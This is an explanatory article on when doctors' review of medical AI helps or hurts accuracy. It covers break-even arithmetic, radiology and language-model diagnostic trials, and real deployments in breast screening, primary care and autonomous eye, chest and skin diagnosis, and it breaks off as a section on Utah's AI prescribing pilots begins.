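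### The break-even calculation

A doctor's review can lower accuracy even if she rarely overturns a correct diagnosis, because an accurate AI produces far more correct diagnoses than errors. Suppose an AI is right on 920 of 1,000 cases, and a doctor who reviews them all corrects 30 per cent of the 80 errors but overturns 5 per cent of the correct diagnoses. She fixes 24 cases and gets 46 wrong that the AI had right, which reduces accuracy from 92 to 89.8 per cent.

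With *a*, *c* and *s* as before (here 0.92, 0.30 and 0.05), review helps when (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *a*·*s*. Dividing both sides by (1 − *a*)*s* gives the break-even condition:

*c*/*s* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

For this AI the right-hand side is 0.92/0.08, or 11.5. To improve on the AI's accuracy, the doctor must be more than 11.5 times as likely to overrule it when it is wrong as when it is right, but she is only 6 times as likely. She would have to either cut the share of correct outputs she overturns from 5 per cent to at most 2.6 per cent, or raise the share of errors she catches from 30 per cent to more than 57.5 per cent.

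| AI's accuracy | Ratio of *c* to *s* needed to break even | Correct outputs that a reviewer who catches 30% of errors can afford to overturn |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 7.5% |
| 90% | 9 | 3.3% |
| 92% | 11.5 | 2.6% |
| 95% | 19 | 1.6% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.3% |

For a yes-or-no diagnosis, a doctor's review improves on the AI's accuracy only if more than half of her overrides are right. This doctor overrode the AI 70 times and was right in 24 of those cases, or 34 per cent. A hospital could estimate that figure by following up only the cases in which she disagreed with the AI.

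The break-even ratio changes if some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose a missed disease is twice as bad as a false alarm, every error the clinician corrects is a missed disease, and every correct output she spoils becomes a false alarm. Her 24 corrections then prevent as much harm as 48 false alarms would cause. She introduces 46, so her review helps slightly, and the break-even ratio falls to 5.75. If she instead removes false alarms and introduces missed diseases, the ratio rises to 23. A hospital therefore needs to know which kinds of mistakes its reviewers correct and which kinds they introduce.

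### Radiologists who saw the AI's predictions

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested how 227 professional radiologists used AI predictions when reading chest X-rays from 324 past Stanford patients. For each patient they assessed, the radiologists gave the probability that a finding was present and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's predicted probabilities, which were based only on the X-ray, and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, meaning the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

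Radiologists differ a lot in skill, so every participant worked both with and without the AI. One group of 33 read the same 60 cases four times, with the AI, with the patient's history, with both and with neither. They waited at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier predictions. Because most of the findings have no definitive test, the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai, who judged every case, as the reference.

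The AI came closer to that reference than 78 per cent of the radiologists did. It scored 0.85 on a standard scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A statistical combination of its predictions with the radiologists' unaided estimates scored 0.88, so the radiologists had information that the AI lacked. Some of it probably came from the clinical history, which brought their estimates 4 per cent closer to the reference.

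Seeing the AI's predictions did not significantly improve the radiologists' diagnoses on average, although it narrowed the gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18.3 per cent. They also took about 4 per cent longer over each patient.

On average, the gains and losses from showing radiologists the AI's predictions roughly cancel. The predictions helped when the AI predicted with high confidence that a finding was absent, and did harm when its prediction was uncertain. They also improved the assessments of radiologists who had been unsure, but worsened those of radiologists who had been confident that nothing was there.

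To see what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The rule is easiest to use with odds. A 20 per cent chance of disease is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and new evidence multiplies the odds by a factor that depends on how strongly it favours disease. They fitted this equation:

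log(final odds) = *b* · log(factor for the AI's prediction) + *d* · log(own odds).

An ideal reasoner would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1. The radiologists had a *b* of 0.26 and a *d* of 0.88, so they gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved. For example, a radiologist might think the chance of disease is 20 per cent when the AI's prediction ought to multiply the odds by nine. The ideal reasoner would raise the estimate to 69 per cent, while a radiologist with these weights would raise it to about 34 per cent.

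The researchers call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias. It wastes information, but on its own it should not make anyone less accurate, because a person who adjusts too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the truth. The harm came from radiologists treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own opinion, although both came from the same X-ray. If a faint shadow has already made a radiologist suspicious, and the AI's prediction reflects the same shadow, she counts it twice.

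This explains why uncertain predictions were the harmful ones. When the AI put the probability between 20 and 60 per cent, the radiologists raised their estimates after seeing it, while the ideal reasoner would have lowered them. A middling prediction can be a reason for someone who has already taken the shadow into account to lower their estimate, because the AI analysed the same shadow and still gave only a middling probability.

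These weights describe the group as a whole, but 48 per cent of the radiologists did improve with the AI. A cash bonus for accuracy made no significant difference, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain the result.

The experiment used past patients and predictions from an academic image classifier from 2019. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examines an AI that radiologists use in practice to look for blood clots in the lungs, and concludes that they exercise active judgement instead of passively accepting or rejecting its output. The radiologists in the experiment also exercised judgement, but they combined two sources of evidence badly.

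### Decision tasks and creation tasks

The same result appears well outside radiology. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, it converted each result into Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

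People working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.64. But they did 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The table breaks down this second comparison.

| Results included | Person plus AI, compared with the better of the two alone (*g*) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 |
| Tasks where the person was better alone | +0.46 |
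| Tasks where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options, such as whether or not a scan shows a collapsed lung. In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Writing a treatment plan is closer to creation. The gain for creation tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two types of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a person creating something can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

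Whether the person or the AI is more accurate alone matters even more. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study by Cabrera and colleagues, which used AI that was 73 per cent accurate on each of several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55 per cent right alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all the AI's answers. In identifying birds, people got 81 per cent right alone and 90 per cent with the AI, more than either managed alone.

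The AI was 73 per cent accurate in both tasks, so the break-even ratio was 0.73/0.27, or 2.7, in each. The bird-watchers were well above it, and must have corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's errors to reach 90 per cent accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. If so, a doctor's review will tend to stop improving the AI's diagnoses at about the time the AI becomes more accurate than she is.

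They also tested whether showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer helped, and found no significant effect of either. Their averages need careful interpretation because results varied widely between experiments and many participants were students or online workers. "The better of the two" is also a demanding standard for a hospital, which may not know in advance whether its doctors or its software will do better on its own patients.

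### Physicians with language models

Almost all of those experiments were too early to include chatbots. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial that later researchers have been trying to explain or improve on. In late 2023, 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All of them could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, picked the most likely one and proposed next steps.

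The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

The estimated benefit was 2 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4 to 8. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that this excludes a large benefit but not a modest one. The doctors may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial tested none of these explanations.

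GPT-4's lead may also exaggerate how much better its diagnoses were. The researchers had refined the prompt they gave GPT-4 when it worked alone, and they ran it only three times. Only 4 of the 19 points for each case depended on the final diagnosis and next steps. The rest were for plausible alternatives and well-argued evidence, which a language model can write out in seconds but a doctor in a hurry may leave half finished.

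The same group then ran a trial on managing patients after diagnosis, which often has no single right answer. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors answered open-ended questions about five cases, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it. That fits the more hopeful result for creation tasks. However, according to *AI Consilium* (2026), the doctors with GPT-4 took longer and did not outperform GPT-4 alone.

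*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better-designed tool could help doctors more. It reused the diagnostic cases from 2023 with a customised GPT-4, which produced its own assessment, listed where that assessment and the doctor's agreed and differed, and critiqued the reasoning behind both. The researchers randomly assigned 70 doctors to two groups. One group saw the AI's assessment before writing their own. The other wrote theirs first, then saw the AI's and revised.

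| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first (averages) | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor first (averages) | 75% | 82% | 87% |

This time the AI clearly helped. Whether doctors saw the AI's assessment first made no significant difference to their overall score, but the trial was designed to detect a gap of 10 points and the observed gap was 3. Doctors who saw the assessment first scored 8.9 per cent better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

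The trial had no separate group working without AI. The 75 per cent is the score for the doctor-first group's initial answers, so some of that group's improvement may have come from looking at the case again. The score for AI alone comes from 30 answers. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference between AI alone and doctors using AI, but a sample that small could easily miss a real difference.

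In the doctor-first group, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the doctor saw the AI's assessment and fell in 12. The increases totaled 102 points and the decreases totaled 13. That ratio is excellent, but these doctors were using the AI to correct themselves, which is much easier than correcting an AI that is usually right. The break-even ratio is lower when the first answer is weaker.

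When the doctor went first, her diagnoses also unexpectedly influenced the AI's, even though the researchers had instructed it to analyse each case before considering what she had written. In a sample they checked, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48 per cent of cases when it had seen them and 3 per cent when it had not. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes the same influence. A doctor who takes the AI's agreement as confirmation may be counting her own opinion twice, an error similar to the radiologists' double counting.

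*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) compares doctors who reached a diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestions with doctors who had access to the AI while they were still working out the diagnosis. Both groups became substantially more accurate, although doctors occasionally replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one from the AI.

All these trials used short written cases, and the ones by Goh, Everett and their colleagues used a model that is now several generations old. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) is closer to clinical practice and includes a randomised study run in April 2026 with GPT-5.4. It uses 100 cases built from real electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a general doctor writes to a specialist for advice. Specialists and other physicians rated 4,249 possible actions by how much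 each would help or harm the patient, and the score gave extra weight to dangerous mistakes.

In the randomised study, 101 generalist doctors each wrote plans for six of these cases, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Their plans were better when they had access to AI, but still scored below those of the leading models alone. Some doctors hardly used the AI, and those who used it sent an average of 1.8 messages per case.

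The doctors often left out good advice that the AI had given them. Wu and colleagues calculate that if the doctors had added all of the AI's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have been better than both the doctors' actual plans and the AI's advice in those conversations. The doctors and the AI had therefore made different mistakes, which is necessary for joint review to outperform both. But the calculation assumes that doctors accept every recommendation. It also compares the combined plans with GPT-5.4 as these doctors had prompted it, and the best AI can do better than that alone.

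The scoring counted an action as missing unless the plan stated it, so a doctor who would obviously arrange a follow-up visit lost credit for not writing it down. The researchers told the doctors to be comprehensive, but I suspect that part of the gap exists because doctors write shorter notes than the software does.

Wu and colleagues also had AI models review one another's advice. This improved the advice only when a strong model made the final decision, and models were better at reviewing other models' answers than their own. The break-even condition applies to AI reviewers as well as doctors. A weak reviewer changes too many right answers to wrong ones, and a reviewer that makes the same mistakes as the original model cannot catch them.

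Unlike the 2023 trial, newer trials mostly find that AI improves doctors' work. But none of these randomised trials shows that doctors with AI do better than the AI alone.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes an August 2026 article in the medical journal JAMA by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors. They argue that once AI reliably outperforms doctors at a task, having doctors correct it will probably make care worse. They cite the 106 experiments and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than AI alone.

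"Worse" in this argument means worse than AI alone. In the 106 experiments, people with AI still beat people alone by 0.74 when the AI was the stronger, so a patient whose only alternative is a doctor without AI has good reason to want the combination. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) adds that two of the essay's four authors have a commercial interest in autonomous care. The essay makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors. The chest X-ray experiment is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because its main results cover two broad findings and a radiologist's report has to cover everything in the image.

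### Objections to the trials

A written case leaves out much of what doctors do, because somebody has already talked to the patient, examined her, ordered the first tests and chosen which facts to record. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *From Tool to Teammate*, the preprint of their trial, that their cases assumed these skills instead of testing them. Goh and colleagues likewise warn against reading their result as a reason to let AI diagnose without a doctor.

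The objection is strong against claims about AI working alone in a clinic, where it would not receive a tidy summary. It is weaker as a defence of the doctor's review, because specialists consulted by letter or message also work from the written record, and in that setting too, doctors with AI scored below AI alone.

Doctors may soon lose their advantage over AI in interviewing patients, too. In 159 simulated consultations that Medical Economics describes, physicians judged a Google system's history-taking favourably 85 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the doctors'. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) uses a similar design, in which doctors and AI systems choose their own questions and base the diagnosis on the answers. Such studies compare doctors with AI but don't test the two together. They also leave out the physical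 examination, which is the best reason to doubt that these results carry over to a ward.

Reference diagnoses can also be wrong, and the break-even calculation is very sensitive to this. In the example with 1,000 cases, the doctor made 24 good overrides and 46 bad ones. If the reference was wrong in 12 of those 46 and she was right, the count becomes 36 good and 34 bad, which means her review helped. Reference errors in just over 1 per cent of cases would therefore reverse the conclusion, if they all fell among the overrides counted as bad. Such errors could also make a reviewer who worsened the diagnoses appear to have improved them.

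To check whether errors in the reference explained their results, Agarwal and colleagues repeated their analysis with a stricter set of cases on which the five experts clearly leaned one way, with a lower threshold for calling a finding present, and with other participants' opinions as the reference. The results stayed much the same, which makes random errors an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out a mistake that most radiologists share.

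Doctors may need more practice with AI to benefit from it. Regular users of language models in the 2023 trial gained 5 points from GPT-4, but the confidence interval, −7 to 16, was too wide to show whether it helped them. The larger gains in the later trial might reflect its better-designed tool, its participants' greater experience with AI, or both.

As training for the X-ray experiment, the radiologists read about the AI's accuracy, went through 50 example patients with its predictions and had to answer comprehension questions. About 60 per cent had used AI tools at work. The radiologists still misjudged how much weight to give the AI's predictions. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Daniel Martin in which radiologists who judged their own accuracy better gained more from AI. Training might therefore help more by showing doctors where they go wrong than by explaining how the software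 works.

Even with perfect training, radiologists would have improved on the AI only slightly, at least in this experiment. The ideal combination of radiologist and AI scored 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. That gain is worth having across millions of scans, but a hospital would have to weigh it against the cost of a radiologist's time on every scan.

### Dividing cases between doctor and AI

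If doctors are bad at combining an AI's diagnosis with their own judgment, a hospital could let the AI decide some cases alone and send the rest to a doctor who doesn't see the AI's answer.

The hypothetical AI that gets 920 of 1,000 cases right shows why this might work. Suppose 700 of its diagnoses are high-confidence, of which 686 (98 per cent) are right, and the other 300 are low-confidence, of which 234 (78 per cent) are right. A doctor who is right 88 per cent of the time on both kinds of case is less accurate than the AI overall. But if she reads only the low-confidence cases, fewer than a third of the total, she gets 264 of them right. That brings the total to 950 and raises accuracy from 92 to 95 per cent.

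Joint review is much more likely to help with the unsure cases, where the break-even ratio is about 3.5, than with the confident ones, where it is 49. Most of the 1,000 cases are confident ones, so a reviewer who spends equal time on every case spends most of her time where she is most likely to do harm.

Agarwal and colleagues worked out how best to divide cases between radiologists and AI in their own data, using one finding, cloudy areas in the lungs. They allowed three options: the AI alone, the radiologist alone, or the radiologist with the AI's prediction. If a missed finding costs less than about $100, the AI should decide nearly every case, because a radiologist's reading costs about $10. As the cost of a miss rises, radiologists should take up to 51 per cent of cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. Compared with having radiologists read everything,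 the division with the fewest costly mistakes also saves about $4.90 per patient.

Having a radiologist work with AI, the arrangement most people have in mind, was rarely the best option. If radiologists learnt to weigh the AI's predictions correctly, the best division of cases would assign many more to radiologists working with AI.

*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) presents a way to identify groups of chest X-rays on which a radiologist's opinion adds something to the algorithm's, even when the algorithm does as well as the radiologist overall. A hospital can also divide the steps of a task between clinician and AI, instead of dividing the cases. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments, out of more than a hundred, that assigned separate parts of the work to person and AI in advance. On average, these combinations did better than either the person or the AI alone,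 but with so few results this could be luck.

Breast screening is a natural place to divide work between AI and radiologists, because most mammograms are normal. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* cites a 2022 study by Leibig and colleagues in which combining the strengths of radiologists and AI gave better results than either alone. MASAI, a large Swedish trial, used AI scores to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram.

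Dividing cases between the AI and doctors has its own risks. In the example, the AI is confident but wrong on 14 patients, and no doctor reviews them. The scheme depends on the AI reporting low confidence when it is likely to be wrong, and its confidence may become less reliable when a hospital buys a new scanner or its patients change. An AI that clears a chest X-ray of one disease may not have checked for another. Doctors who receive only difficult cases may also start to read them differently, a possibility that Agarwal and colleagues leave for later work.

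A hospital that divides cases between AI and doctors has automated the decisions on some cases and left the rest entirely to doctors. This creates a new decision, because someone must set the rule for how confident the AI has to be for a case to skip a doctor's review. Whoever sets that threshold will need doctors to keep reading a random sample of the cleared cases, without seeing the AI's answers, to check whether the 98 per cent figure still holds.

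## Who makes the decision when AI is used in clinics

Clinics already use AI at almost every level of the automation scale, from warnings that a clinician can ignore to test results that no doctor checks. The table lists examples roughly in order of how much the AI decides on its own. All are real deployments except the drafted reports, which come from products still under review.

| Use of AI | Who looks at the case | Who can overrule the AI | Who signs |
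|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings in primary care, Kenya | The treating clinician | The same clinician | The same clinician |
| Alerts in breast screening, Germany | Two radiologists | The radiologist who gets the alert | Radiologists |
| Risk scores in breast screening, Sweden | One radiologist for most women, two for those at highest risk | The radiologists reading the scan | Radiologists |
| Drafted chest X-ray reports | One radiologist | The same radiologist | The same radiologist |
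| Eye, chest and skin checks without a doctor | A specialist if the AI finds something, otherwise nobody | A specialist, but only on positive results | Nobody, if the result is clear |
| Prescriptions in Utah, final phase | A doctor, for a sample and for cases the AI passes on | Nobody, before a routine prescription goes out | A company doctor, at least for renewals |

According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the strongest evidence that AI helps clinicians comes from breast screening and colonoscopy, because researchers have run randomised trials of AI in both.

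### Warnings a clinician can ignore

Penda Health, a network of medical centres in Nairobi, first gave its clinicians software with fixed decision trees. This reminded them what to do about some common conditions but didn't cover the variety of patients who came in. Penda then tried a language model. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that the model improved some care, but that Penda still had to find a way to step in at the important moments without causing alert fatigue, in which clinicians see so many warnings that they stop reading them.

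The redesigned tool, AI Consult, checks the patient's record in the background while the clinician fills it in. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow if it has advice, and red for a warning that the clinician must open before moving on. The clinician does not have to follow the warning and will sometimes be right not to, having talked to the patient when the software has only what the clinician typed.

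The study compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool at 15 clinics. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. The study found no significant difference in how patients felt afterwards.

This is clearly augmentation, because the clinicians were free to ignore the tool's warnings and sometimes did. Even with the tool, they ended roughly one visit in five with a red warning still showing. Some of those warnings must have been wrong or irrelevant, and others were presumably good advice that a busy clinician ignored. To find out which, a clinic would have to follow up the ignored warnings, much as a hospital could follow up a doctor's overrides.

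### An alert after the radiologist has decided

In Germany, two radiologists read every screening mammogram independently. If either sees something suspicious, they discuss the scan with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, and the woman returns for more tests only if the suspicion remains. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the PRAIM study, which covers 461,818 women screened between July 2021 and February 2023 at 12 sites that added AI to this system without removing either reader.

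The software, made by the Berlin company Vara, tags more than half of all scans as "normal" in the radiologist's list, where she sees the tag before opening the scan. For the 1.5 per cent of scans it rates most suspicious, it shows an alert only if she has judged the scan clear. The alert marks the suspicious area and prompts her to look again, and she can accept or reject it.

The software prepared an alert for 3,959 of the 260,739 women in the AI group. It showed only 2,233 of these alerts, because in the other cases the radiologist had already seen a problem. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 (48 per cent) of the alerts shown, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. According to Eisemann and colleagues, screening would otherwise have missed all 204 cancers.

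The radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, half of those they saw, so they were not just approving whatever the software flagged. Nobody knows yet how often they were right to reject an alert, because a cancer they wrongly dismissed may not be detected for two or three years.

The alert works well partly because the radiologist has already formed her own opinion when it appears, but she can still dismiss it by herself. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a stricter arrangement, which a Swedish study called ScreenTrustCAD also tried. The AI acts as a third reader, and a high enough score sends the scan to the consensus conference even if no radiologist flagged it. The radiologists there still make the final decision, but they make it together.

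The "normal" tag is more worrying because it appears first. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged scans and 30 seconds on scans with neither a tag nor an alert. Scans of healthy breasts are easier to read, so this difference does not prove that the tag made radiologists careless. They also found 20 cancers among the tagged scans in the AI group, so they were still examining at least some of those scans, but it is unknown how many cancers they missed.

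After statistical adjustment, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women and screening without it found 5.7, while the share of women recalled was about the same. The adjustment matters a lot because PRAIM was not a randomised trial, and radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI viewer. Some used it to read the scans tagged normal and then switched to their usual software, partly because the AI viewer lacked a zoom function they liked. This left the AI group with too many easy scans. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to comparable cases, and several other methods gave similar results, but a randomised trial would have avoided the problem. Vara's staff helped to write the study.

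The researchers then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged normal, which no site did. Radiologists would have had 56.7 per cent less reading to do. In the AI group, 1,905 women would have avoided a recall, but screening would have missed the 20 of them who had cancer.

### One reader or two

In the AI group of Sweden's MASAI trial, one radiologist instead of two read most women's mammograms. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes how software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of scans should get each score. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan without AI, and the second could see the first's conclusion, as is normal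 in that region.

The radiologists in the AI group saw the score before they read the scan. For scores of 8 to 10, the software could also mark suspicious areas, but only after the radiologist had looked at the scan without them. The radiologist could recall the woman, clear her, or take a difficult scan to a meeting with a colleague. The AI could not recall or clear anyone.

The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two groups. The table combines results from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, with the final results from Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*.

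| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists using AI did 44 per cent less reading and found 76 more cancers, an increase of 29 per cent. They recalled 83 more women, so false alarms barely increased.

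An interval cancer is one that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years. The trial used these cancers as its main measure because finding more cancers at screening is only useful if it prevents later harm. It was designed to rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20 per cent with AI. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly met its limit of 1.20.

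ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports a 12 per cent reduction in interval cancers. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance, so this result does not show that AI reduces them.

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared in the following two years, since the rates work out at about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Some of the gap may be chance. The remaining 65 or so extra cancers might have been found at the next screening, so that AI gave the women an earlier diagnosis, or they might never have caused trouble. Of the 76, 23 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and sometimes never do. The other 53 were invasive and mostly small. Later screening rounds should show which explanation is closer to the truth.

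The MASAI trial involved both automation and augmentation. In an earlier analysis of 39,996 women in the AI group, Lång and colleagues report that 36,815 (92 per cent) had a score of 1 to 9. For these women, the software automatically assigned the scan to one radiologist instead of the usual two. That radiologist had advice from the AI but made the recall decision.

In practice, the radiologists decided which women to recall. The software put a special flag on the 490 scans with the highest scores, about 1 per cent of the total, and the researchers told radiologists to recall these women unless the flag was an obvious false alarm. The radiologists recalled 189, of whom 136 had cancer, and cleared the other 301.

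The later results limit how many of those 301 decisions could have been wrong. About 82 women in the whole AI group, which includes these 301, had an interval cancer. Even if all 82 were among the 301, the radiologists were right about the other 219, or 73 per cent, as far as anyone could tell within two years. The true share is probably much higher, because interval cancers also occur among women with lower scores. By the break-even rule, then, the review made these flags more accurate. Someone who considers a missed cancer many times worse than an unnecessary recall might not find the review worthwhile, but only if the number of missed cancers was close to 82.

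The researchers showed radiologists the scores to influence them, hoping they would search harder when they knew the risk was high and be less inclined to recall healthy women when they knew it was low. The number of false alarms hardly changed, which Lång and colleagues take as a sign that the influence did no harm. They also warn that radiologists might come to rely too much on the AI once studies have shown it to be safe. A trial can't rule this out, because everyone in it is paying attention.

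Like Vara's "normal" tag, the low scores raise the question of whether software alone should clear a scan. Among 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, radiologists found six cancers, or one for every 5,000 or so scans. At the 50 scans an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, radiologists would read for about 100 hours to find each cancer. A health service could probably save more lives by using those hours for something else, but it would have to accept that software alone had cleared six women who had cancer. Lång and colleagues prefer to leave the recall decision with radiologists, partly because the legal position of AI that reads scans alone is uncertain.

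The saving in staff time is smaller than one might expect from the 44 per cent figure, because reading normal mammograms is quick and radiologists also have to examine the women they recall. Across the 80,000 women in the earlier analysis, the saving came to 4.6 months of one radiologist's time.

MASAI used one brand of X-ray machine, one AI system and 16 radiologists at a single reading centre. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone, so a clinic staffed by beginners might not get the same results. The trial shows that one radiologist with AI can do at least as well as two without it, but because no group had the AI decide by itself, it doesn't show how much the radiologist contributes to that result. ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* reports that several screening programmes in Sweden and Denmark already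 use AI, largely because they are short of staff, and that randomised trials are under way in Norway, Australia and the UK.

### Reports that AI drafts

The chest X-ray products from Aidoc and Harrison.ai would draft the radiologist's report. They have the FDA's breakthrough status but not its clearance. The radiologist would see the X-ray and the draft, make any changes she wanted and approve the final text.

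A doctor who reviews an AI-drafted report has as much formal authority as the radiologists in MASAI, who also made the final decision. But those radiologists started with a number and had to interpret the image themselves, while she starts with finished sentences, many of which state that something is absent, such as fluid around the lungs or a broken rib. To catch an omission, she has to search the image for something the draft gives her no reason to look for.

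A radiology report also contains many more claims than a recall decision. Suppose a draft makes 15 statements, each with a 99.5 per cent chance of being right, and that the errors are independent. The chance that the whole draft is right is 0.995¹⁵, or about 93 per cent. A radiologist who approves 100 such drafts a day will see about seven that contain a mistake, though most of the mistakes will probably be trivial. To find them, she has to check 1,500 statements.

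The German alert suggests a safer design, in which the radiologist first notes what she sees and the software then compares her notes with its own findings. But this would save much less time. A draft is attractive mainly because she doesn't have to compose the report herself, and a hospital that buys the software to clear a backlog will want her to start from the draft.

### Results that no doctor checks

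A few products already make some diagnostic decisions alone. The oldest in regular use, IDx-DR, screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can blind people with diabetes. It was the first such system authorised by the FDA, in 2018, and its maker now sells it as LumineticsCore. A member of staff at an ordinary doctor's practice photographs the patient's eyes. The software then either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months, and no doctor needs to interpret the photographs.

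The trial behind the authorisation enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The system detected 87 per cent of the patients who had more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91 per cent of those who did not. Although it missed the other 13 per cent, retinopathy screening is an unusually good task to automate, because many people with diabetes skip their eye examination altogether and the disease usually develops slowly enough for next year's test to catch it.

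An eye specialist checks the software's decision only when it refers a patient. The specialist can therefore correct the mistake if a healthy patient is referred, but a patient who has the disease and is cleared won't be checked again for a year. The family doctor could in theory disagree with the software, but the practice bought it because most family doctors can't read a photograph of a retina.

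ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, works in much the same way on chest X-rays. In 2022 it received the mark that allows its sale in the European Union. It issues the final report when it is highly confident that an X-ray is normal, and leaves all others to a radiologist. In a Danish test on 1,529 past patients, it could have reported 28 per cent of the normal X-rays without a radiologist. That was only 7.8 per cent of all the X-rays, because most of these hospital patients had abnormal X-rays and the software is deliberately cautious.

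In England, some hospitals use software called DERM, made by Skin Analytics, to sort patients whose family doctors suspect skin cancer. Staff photograph the mole or patch of skin through a magnifying lens, and DERM classifies it as harmless or as needing a dermatologist. In 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the National Health Service on what to use, recommended DERM for three years while hospitals collect more evidence. Hospitals can have a dermatologist check the cases DERM labels harmless or discharge those patients on its result alone, so whether a dermatologist or the software makes the final decision in these cases depends on the hospital.

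Autonomous diagnosis has grown slowly considering how long it has been legal. An analysis of American insurance claims in the journal *NEJM AI* found about 15,000 claims for AI eye examinations between 2018 and mid-2023, although more than 30 million Americans have diabetes. Claims undercount use because some clinics never bill for the test, but so few claims hardly suggest that AI is taking over eye examinations. All three products also do a narrow job and refer doubtful cases to a specialist.

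### Utah's prescribing pilots

Prescribing is a treatment decision, but it usually requires making or confirming a diagnosis first. In 2024 Utah set up an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can temporarily suspend particular rules for a company to see what happens. Utah has used this power to let AI prescribe.

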